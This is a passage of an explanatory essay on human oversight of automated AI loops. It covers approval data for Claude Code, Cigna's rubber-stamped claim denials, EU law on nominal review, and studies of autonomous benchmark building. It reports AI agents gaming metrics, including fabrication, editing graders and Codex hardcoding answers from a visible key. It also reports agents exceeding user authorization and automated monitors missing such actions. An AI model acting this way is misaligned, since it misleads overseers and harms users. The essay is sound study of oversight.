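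Another commenter doubted that a limited request could lead to an agent, since a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not need an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, and the plan it suggests can still involve creating an agent. He thought that anyone who could write a properly limited goal would have solved most of the safety problem. The commenter replied that he wrote such a goal every time he used Google Maps. A further comment pointed out that this works because Google has already narrowed the search to routes, and that narrowing it safely is the hard part.

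Designers of narrow optimizers have usually already limited the possible answers. A route planner can return only routes, and REINVENT can return only strings that represent molecules. None of those strings means "connect me to the robots", however well REINVENT searches. Armstrong's argument applies only if the possible answers include changes to the optimizer's own role and the optimizer can predict what those changes would achieve. To favour a disguised plan, it must also predict how its users will react.

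Version A meets none of these conditions. A system like SAGA comes closer, because the language model in its planner can write about laboratories, software and people. If someone asked it how to speed up the search for antibiotics, it could suggest removing the chemist's review. This would be ordinary engineering advice, which it could have learned from human writing without any wish to be free of her.

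### Running the answer in a loop

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story and essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, imagines a language model giving advice of this sort. The model is highly capable, but it only predicts text, keeps no memory between answers and has no goals. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short script that does three things:

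1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would carry the idea out.
3. It runs that code at once, without showing it to anyone.

In the story, the user reads the script, decides not to run it and follows the first piece of advice. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or ordered a great many paperclips. In the worst case, one copy of the model identifies poor coordination among the copies and writes code to fix it. Later copies add a shared database and shut down less organized branches, eventually producing a self-improving system even though the underlying model never changes.

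The model in this story suggests the script because it is a good answer to the question. Nobody builds an agent on purpose, and the model has no plan to become one. Veedrac's title refers to this danger, which comes from being very good at finding answers that work, including agents. The part that makes the system an agent can be as crude as "a bunch of janky generated scripts".

Where agency arises depends on the definition. By Karnofsky's definition, it arises when the user runs the script, because software then carries out the model's ideas. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, the first version of the script is not yet an agent, because it never reads the results of the code it runs. If every shop rejected its orders, it would continue down the same list. It begins to adapt only in Veedrac's continuation, when code written after the user runs the script has the copies record what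 happened and pass this on to later copies.

The story is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how probable its worst case is, and that case would happen only if a long series of untested programs worked. Even the first script would have needed repairs. It calls the model through a command that the model made up, and one of its variables is misspelled, so the requests for code would have left out the idea.

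Running a model's code without permission checks, the less dramatic part of the story, is now common practice. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, does this in a loop. The execution argument also applies to narrow optimizers. A molecule designer cannot write the script that connects it to a robot, but an engineer or a coding agent can. That change is as small as the one from `report` to `execute` in Karnofsky's sketch.

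Some writers expect agency to come from the model as well as from the loop. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" to describe behaviour: a system that can complete a long project has to keep overcoming obstacles, and so behaves as if it wants the result. One participant in that discussion agreed that language models do not seem to have preferences that are consistent over time unless a prompt or scaffold is designed to produce them. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces our intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example of it evolved biologically. This dispute matters more for future general systems than for a molecule designer, which depends on its scaffold for any apparent persistence.

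### Services with limited powers

Drexler's main reply is that people can have everything they want from advanced AI without a single general agent. People value services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and specialized systems can provide each one. Developing new services is itself a service that other systems can provide, so the collection as a whole can become as capable as any general agent. In a *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which would still be a translation app even if it handled puns in hundreds of languages better than any human.

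Drexler and Gwern disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define "agent" differently. Gwern counts any system that chooses its own actions, including one that only adjusts its own training. Drexler argues against a general agent that modifies itself and pursues broad goals, but he allows for agents with stable, limited tasks. Gwern would call version B an agent, and Drexler would call it a service. If companies replaced every version A with a version B, both predictions would be correct.

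Drexler also argues that strong optimization keeps a system on its task, because effort spent on anything else lowers its performance. This is true only to the extent that the score captures the task. For example, the recommenders on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site could also raise their scores by changing their audience.

High-frequency trading programs place orders too quickly for a person to approve each one, but their owners tightly restrict which actions they can take. A commenter on Armstrong's post described them as simple, repetitive and "mostly just fast". A program can therefore act without a person approving each step and still have no control over what business its firm is in.

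Trading may be an unusually favourable case, because a firm can express many of its limits as numbers, such as the largest position a program may hold. Someone automating the management of a laboratory would find it harder to list everything the software must not do. Limits also have to work as fast as the system they restrain, as the rapid losses at the trading firm Knight Capital showed in 2012.

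There is also a market for the kind of agent that Drexler considers unnecessary. An owner who wants more money might rather tell one system to earn it than direct a collection of services. Drexler sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects that people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, partly because many have long dreamed of doing so.

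### Leaving the steps and giving up the target

The economic argument gives people a reason to stop approving individual steps, but a much weaker one to stop choosing the goal. Drexler separates three roles for people in automated research. Participation means acting inside the loop, where a person can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for problems so that someone can intervene. He argues that people can guide and monitor basic AI research from outside the loop, so they need not slow it down.

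The same arithmetic that counts against participation supports him here. Suppose the engineer stops reviewing individual experiments but halts the loop for one hour each week to reconsider its metric. Removing that hour would make the loop only 0.6 percent faster, whether an experiment takes five minutes or 30 seconds. She would lose even less if she let the loop run while she thought.

This conclusion depends on how often the target needs attention. A faster loop finds the easy improvements sooner, and then any ways of gaming the score, so the metric needs revising sooner. Suppose the engineer needs an hour to revise the metric after every 100 experiments, and the loop has to wait for her. With five-minute experiments, handing the revision to a program would speed up the loop by 12 percent. With 30-second experiments, it would make the loop 2.2 times as fast. If a loop needs new targets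 often enough, setting them becomes another step that slows it down, and there is again pressure to automate that step.

People may also give up control of the metric because they expect a better result. Du and colleagues automated SAGA's objectives for this reason, not to save review time. This is closer to Gwern's learning argument, which counts choosing what to optimize among the useful things a system can learn. The evidence for that argument is mixed, since Zhang and colleagues got their best solver with a fixed objective set by people. In both projects, people still chose the goal that the objectives were meant to serve.

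Drexler expects people to keep control of the most important decisions, even under competition. He accepts that speed will favour machines in tactical tasks such as guiding missiles, but argues that strategy allows time for thought. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate response to an attack. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose among them.

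Drexler adds that a leader short of time could scan a menu of such options and quickly choose one by instinct. She would keep her formal authority and lose very little speed. But if the system wrote the menu and all the options led to much the same result, she would have little influence over the strategy, even though competition had not forced her to give up formal authority over it.

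## Do human approvals still change what automated systems do?

A programmer working with a coding agent may make hundreds of decisions in a day, while a leader choosing from a menu of options makes one at a time. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, paused by default before running a command or changing a file so that the user could approve or refuse. These responses leave records, which makes coding one of the few fields where researchers can measure what approvals do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts.

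That figure is weak evidence that people click without reading, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and one of them is dangerous. A user who stops only that one prevents the harm but still approves 99.9 percent of requests, almost the same rate as a user who approves everything. To tell such users apart, we need to know how often people stop the requests they should stop.

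People also respond differently to different kinds of request. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Users can reject a plan to ask for changes, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. But their decisions about plans often change what happens next, as long as the agent follows the revised plan.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people stop bad requests. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

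Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a language model that reviews each action in the user's place, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89 percent. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the check allowed. The full results follow from these numbers:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
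|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands the check caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. A person reviewing the commands the check let through would therefore have stopped very few more.

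Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. By that point approval was close to a formality, especially since a real agent might respond to a refusal by doing the same thing another way.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could destroy something they need. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it used the results to justify letting that product run with fewer interruptions.

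Anthropic found a smaller difference in real work. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

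The automated check makes mistakes too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account of the system, reports that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop dangerous commands in real work.

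Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But many of its users reviewed little before the check was introduced. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had at some point chosen that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

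People who let an automated check approve individual steps can still write the rules it applies. The check blocks more than 20 kinds of action by default, and users can add to the list and specify which outside services they trust. They also need a way to tell whether the check works, which is harder when the check is an AI system. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

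### Supervising without approving

A person can stop approving each step and still supervise the work by staying ready to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users of Claude Code do this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40 percent of the time.

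More experienced users interrupted the agent on about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. If the experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less. Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign of active monitoring and concludes that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the increase less weight, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

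The increase might disappear if we counted actions instead of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt set off about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If prompts from new and experienced users in the autonomy study set off those same numbers of actions, new users would have interrupted once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. But expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the product, so this calculation shows only that more interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision.

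Anthropic offers other explanations for its result. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may have approved individual actions mainly because that was the default setting. Programmers can also test and compare an agent's work before releasing it, which makes supervision from a distance easier than in most other fields.

The reasons for interruptions are more informative than their number. Anthropic had its model Claude infer these reasons from the records of 500,000 interruptions rather than asking users. Claude classified 32 percent as cases where the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which changes the course of the work. In another 17 percent, it classified the agent as slow, stuck or doing too much. It found that users changed the requirements partway through the task in only 5 percent.

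An interruption also has to come in time. A user who notices that an agent has rewritten the wrong file can restore the old version, but she cannot recall an email already sent to a customer. Only 0.8 percent of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its other customers' software appeared irreversible, so correcting a mistake afterward would usually be enough. For irreversible actions, a person has to decide beforehand, and approving each one is still the obvious way to do that.

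Existing data on interruptions do not show how many problems users missed, so they cannot settle whether experienced users are supervising or have given up. A researcher could test this by repeating the planted-command experiment with people who have switched approvals off. The agent would begin a simulated series of harmful actions, and the researcher would record how many users interrupted it before the damage was done.

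### Who decides what counts as done

Approvals of individual commands matter less if the user still controls the goal. For its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute each decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent of planning decisions, which include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20 percent of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

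This division resembles version B of the molecule program, in which the chemist chooses the properties and the program picks each experiment. It is also consistent with how users readily approve commands but send back more than a third of plans. This evidence suggests that most people who work interactively with a coding agent still set many of its targets.

However, the study covered only interactive sessions, and Anthropic notes that other use makes up a substantial share of the total. An overnight loop such as autoresearch has nobody present to make planning decisions after it starts. Even in some interactive sessions, the agent did most of the planning, which the average hides. When the agent made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. Session records also can't show whether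 less human direction would have made the work better or worse, because that requires experiments that vary the amount of direction.

### What developers do instead of watching

Usage records show what people clicked but not what they were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. They identified four kinds of oversight:

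- **Control in advance.** Developers write standing instructions and list what the agent must never do, such as delete certain files.
- **Joint planning.** They draft a plan with the agent, break the task into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial part of the code themselves.
- **Monitoring during the work.** They follow the agent's actions or its written reasoning and stop it if it goes wrong.
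- **Review afterwards.** They read the finished code, run tests and ask for repairs.

The developers rarely monitored running agents, and most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning. This seems to conflict with the idea that experienced users have moved from approving actions to actively monitoring agents. But these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. They had put their effort into planning, partly to make the later review easier.

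Much of that review relied on shortcuts. Developers assumed an agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. They treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything that looked wrong, and they trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

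That developer was fully attentive and had the authority to refuse, but may not have been able to recognize an error. The other shortcuts can also fail. In Ju's particle-physics project, a version passed the original tests even though its results had changed. An agent's plan is a good guide to its work only if the agent follows it, and several developers described agents that went off on tangents or forgot earlier decisions.

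Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could check completely. They also found exceptions, such as a developer who read and approved every line because colleagues had to make decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Others in the study let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake matters little. How closely developers looked therefore depended partly on how serious an error would be.

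Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all the interviews were held in July and August 2025. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may have different habits. The interviews are better evidence of how a capable person's review can become superficial than of how often it does.

### Why attention fades

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these lapses come more from the job than from carelessness. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, predicting their consequences and granting permission. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. Under that load, people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. After enough prompts, they develop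 approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The longer-term part of the argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. She then has to step in mainly in rare and difficult cases, the ones she is now least prepared to handle. In version A of the molecule program, the chemist judges compounds every day. After a year with version B, she might look closely at a compound only when the program had made a serious mistake, and she would be out of practice at recognizing one.

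Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." The evidence is stronger for attention fading within a session than for skill declining over months. The results from Anthropic's testers are consistent with fading attention, but they compare different people, so other explanations are possible. For the loss of skill, the paper relies on studies of other kinds of automation, early research on writing with AI and programmers' own accounts. None of these measured the same people's ability to oversee an agent before and after long use.

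The paper also describes how users' fatigue could affect the systems themselves. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve without thinking, and the resulting approvals become the next round of training data. This would be a retraining loop of the kind that Perdomo and colleagues analysed, with the users' attention as the thing that changes. It could arise without anyone intending it, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop and do not report observing it.

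Their remedies fall into two groups. Some help a reviewer think more carefully about a single decision. She can write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Designers can also reserve approvals for consequential steps and group related changes so that she can judge them together. The paper and Anthropic largely agree on this point, since both want automated checks to handle routine matters and spare people's attention.

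Other remedies are up to the organization, which can require breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. The organization can choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from an approval. It can also plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them.

The most direct way to test whether an approval is nominal is to plant errors. If a laboratory slipped ten flawed batches into the chemist's queue over several months, a reviewer who catches half of such flaws would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so if the chemist missed them all, the laboratory could be fairly sure that her review was not working. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, and the laboratory would have to remove the flawed batches before the robots made them.

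Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. People may also learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. Users may dislike the extra steps, since early evidence suggests they prefer systems that let them rely on the machine. Slower reviews also strengthen the economic argument for removing the reviewer. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each five-minute experiment, removing her would make the loop three times as fast. If a remedy doubles her time to 20 minutes, removing her would make it five times as fast.

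One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. But a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users may be an early sign that they are adapting.

### Signing 300,000 denials

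Approvals can become nominal without fatigue if an organization designs them that way. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The system was a simple matching rule and not a learning algorithm. According to company documents and former employees, it worked in three steps:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures that it would pay for, together with the diagnoses that justified each one.
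2. Software compared incoming claims with the list and marked any that did not match.
3. Company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor signed 121,000 denials in the same period. A former Cigna doctor said of the batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

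Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A careful review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests under review, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. With PXDX, it could reject them at almost no cost while each denial still had a doctor's signature.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect, and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It declined to answer further questions about how the process worked.

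If the former employees' account is right, these approvals fail both parts of the test for nominal approval. A doctor who never opens the file will almost never decide differently from the software and would not notice a mistake. The article opens with a patient whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected the claim, and a second company doctor upheld the rejection because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found the test medically necessary.

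A single reversal doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so most errors would never have come to light. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee's figures for a different group, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans who had asked for approval before treatment. They appealed about one in five denials, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials was probably lower than 80 percent.

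Human decisions still shaped what PXDX did, but the doctors who signed the letters did not make them. In 2014, Cigna managers considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Cigna estimated in a presentation that the change would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. The managers added the test, and that one decision affected more claims than a conscientious doctor could have reviewed in years.

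Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna plans sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require.

### When the law treats a review as nominal

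A company can satisfy a rule that requires a human signature without any real review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is meant to prevent this. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract. The article allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

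Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely confirm automatically generated results without any actual influence on them. The decision still counts as solely automated. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A European insurer that had its doctors sign denials without opening the files would probably fail this test.

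The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the idea in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

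The judgment comes close to the test for nominal approval because both depend on how much the human step changes in practice. It is also hard to apply for the same reason that the 97 percent approval rate is hard to interpret. A loan officer who checks every application carefully might still agree with nearly every score, so a court would need to know what she did with applicants whose scores were misleading.

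In late 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By spring 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states had dropped that change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category covers certain uses in areas such as employment and education. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

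In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find a gap in the EU AI Act between designing for oversight and carrying it out. An organization that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to implement the oversight measures the developer specified. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it assumes that a person can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and safely halt or reverse it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely tried to follow their agents' behaviour as it happened.

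Even a well-designed system can end up with an overseer in name only. Anthropic's testers could read and refuse any command, yet most approved the dangerous one. To detect this, an organization would have to measure how people perform over time, as well as what the software allows them to do.

Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Parliament and the Council agreed on this new timetable for the high-risk rules in May 2026, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported.

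Many automation loops will remain outside both laws. Article 22 does not cover a program that proposes molecules, because the program doesn't make decisions about individual people. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the AI Act. Unless some other rule applies, the chemist's laboratory can decide whether her approval has to be more than a formality.

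## What happens when a loop runs with less human direction?

If the chemist's approval becomes a formality, the laboratory may lose nothing, because the program might choose just as well without her. To measure what her direction adds, a researcher would have to run the same loop with different amounts of it and compare the results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Aligning Autoresearch* for a job that consists largely of choosing a target.

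### Building a benchmark with more or less direction

The job was to build a benchmark, a set of problems that measures what AI systems can do. Its author has to decide which ability to test, find material for the problems and settle how to grade the answers. A useful benchmark is hard for the best models, since one on which every model scores close to 100 cannot show which model is better. Li and colleagues' system, AutoBenchmark, builds benchmarks for AI research agents by repeating these steps ten times:

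1. An agent that runs on the language model Muse Spark 1.1 writes or revises ten tasks, with grading rules and a reference solution for each.
2. Muse Spark and a weaker model attempt the tasks.
3. Muse Spark also reviews the benchmark on five criteria, including whether the tasks are correct and feasible.

Each new version starts from the hardest earlier version that passed the whole review. Without the review, the agent could lower the scores by writing tasks that nobody can solve.

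Li and colleagues varied what a person told the agent at the start. In one run, the agent received only general rules and chose the subject itself. In other runs, a person either named the subject in one sentence or wrote a detailed specification and selected source material. The directed runs covered two subjects. Rebuttal Bench asks whether a scientist's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench asks for a research idea that isn't already a known dead end. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the loop, then attempted the best version from each run:

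| Human direction | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Subject chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Rebuttal Bench | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Rebuttal Bench | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Graveyard Bench | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | Graveyard Bench | 84.4 |

A lower score means a harder benchmark, which is more useful if the tasks are sound. Detailed direction also lowered the scores of the three other models in the study, by 28 to 46.5 points compared with the undirected benchmark. The single sentence had much less effect on Rebuttal Bench, where it changed those models' scores by less than six points, and one model scored slightly higher than it had on the undirected benchmark.

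The score of 98.0 comes from a single undirected run that chose its own subject. Another run might have picked a subject that models find harder, so the gap between 98.0 and the other scores mixes the effects of direction and subject. The comparison between brief and detailed direction avoids this problem because the subject stays the same. In that comparison, Claude's score fell by 17.2 points on Rebuttal Bench and 6.3 on Graveyard Bench.

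The second of those differences could come from a different result on a single task, since the test has only ten tasks, each worth up to 10 points. The score of another model that took no part in the loop, Nvidia's Nemotron, fell more on Graveyard Bench, from 75.4 to 52. Detailed direction also combined written instructions with hand-picked sources, so the study cannot separate their effects. The person may have helped mainly by choosing good material.

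The reviews show why the score alone was a poor guide. In the undirected run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, although the first failed all five criteria and the third failed only two. One review found that the answers had leaked into files the solvers could read. In the Rebuttal Bench run with detailed direction, the fifth version had the lowest score so far but failed the feasibility check. The loop went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had reached a lower score and passed every check. People chose these criteria before the run, and an AI model applied them. The same model also wrote the benchmark, so it may have missed errors that a different reviewer would have caught.

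These results are compatible with Athanor, where agents with a one-sentence instruction trained a model about as good as the developer's own. Zhou and colleagues had already supplied six tests and a rule for averaging them, whereas AutoBenchmark's agent was given a sentence that named the subject and had to work out most of what was worth testing.

### Guidance in the middle of a run

A third benchmark provides a cleaner comparison. SilentTrain Bench asks an AI system to repair faults that make a model train badly without producing an error message. After five versions, Muse Spark still scored above 92, and the agent's revisions had stopped making the tasks harder. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. One copy continued alone. The other received three instructions from a person:

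- Give the solver a job that takes several hours.
- Build the task from the complete source files instead of imitations based on excerpts.
- Grade a repair by testing how the program behaves, using the original fault for comparison, instead of relying on a fixed checker.

| Model attempting the benchmark | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer, the weaker model in the loop | 85.6 | 54.2 |
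| Nemotron, outside the loop | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The two copies had the same agent, subject, sources and first five versions, so the guidance is the most likely cause of the gap. But this was only one split, and the copy that continued alone might have recovered with more rounds.

Li and colleagues describe the instructions as advice on how to build the benchmark, since none of them changed the ability it was meant to measure. But in the terms used for the six decisions, the instruction about grading changed the proxy metric. The person changed it without approving any of the agent's individual steps, which is the kind of guidance from outside the loop that Drexler recommended.

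The engineer Eric Jang had a similar experience when he rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo and ran an autoresearch loop on the project. According to the discussion of that loop in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, language models run experiments and tune settings well but struggle to choose the next question and get out of dead ends. This is one person's experience with one project. Li and colleagues expect the advantage of human direction to change as models improve, and suggest repeating their test to track it.

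### Eight ways to raise a score without doing the work

Once people have fixed a metric, a loop may find ways to improve the number that they did not want. Li and colleagues sorted the metric gaming they observed in autonomous research into eight categories. The examples here apply them to the molecule program:

| Category | What it would look like in a molecule search |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | The agent writes results for simulations it never ran |
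| Altering the grader | It edits the docking program so that every molecule appears to bind well |
| Leaking test data | It trains a predictor on measurements reserved for checking that predictor |
| Omission | It runs ten simulations of a molecule and reports only the best |
| Substitution | It tests molecules against an easier enzyme than the one the chemist named |
| Skipping the work | It submits a known drug as a new design |
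| Overfitting | It knows that half the test molecules are active and forces its predictions to match |
| Exploiting the measurement | It adds atoms that raise the docking score but don't improve real binding |

Some shortcuts, such as fabrication, would be dishonest in any project, but others are hard to distinguish from good engineering. Li and colleagues mention a competition to train a small language model quickly, in which agents halted training the moment the model reached the required score. The evaluation group METR needed the competition's human maintainer to separate such fragile gains from real improvements. A program could measure speed and accuracy, but people still had to decide which results were acceptable.

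In preliminary tests, the agents rarely gamed the metric when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Li and colleagues had so few natural examples of gaming that they inserted artificial ones into records of honest work. The resulting collection, HackBench, contains 169 records, 41 with natural examples and 128 with inserted ones. HackBench cannot be used to estimate how often agents game their metrics, because every record contains at least one case.

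HackBench shows that metric gaming is hard to find afterwards. A typical record contains 264 commands, only one of which games the metric. Li and colleagues asked AI models to identify the offending commands and scored them on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65. If a person lets a loop run overnight and has another model check the record in the morning, the check will probably miss some gaming.

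### Two agents and a visible answer key

An ordinary project's design can also lead to metric gaming by accident. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve an app that checks how well people have memorized the Quran. The app receives an automatic transcript of a recording and has to identify the verses and split the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The researchers added up the errors on these three tasks, so a perfect program would score about 0 and an empty one scored 2.

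Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did the job in three runs each. Both started from an empty program and could run up to 30 experiments in an hour. They could edit their own code but not the scoring code. Codex's programs had an average error of 0.007, which looks more than ten times better than Claude Code's 0.078.

All six programs used the same general method, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments. It gained most of its final advantage later, largely by writing the answers for individual recordings into its code. Its three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Writing in the answers was easy because the scoring code printed the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong, and the agents were improving their programs on the same recordings that determined the score.

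The instructions did not prohibit memorizing answers. The agents were supposed to stop at the limit on time or experiments, or after about 15 experiments without an improvement. Claude Code stopped before reaching any of these limits, after 12 or 13 experiments in total, and refused to write special cases for single recordings. Both agents therefore decided for themselves what the target left unspecified. Codex took the number literally, while Claude Code added a preference for general solutions and, in effect, its own stopping rule.

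Askarbekuly and colleagues call the two patterns "metric-maximizer" and "generalizer". They apply the names to the programs from this experiment and don't claim that either agent would behave the same way elsewhere. Three runs per agent on one task would be weak evidence for that broader claim.

### What the hidden recordings showed

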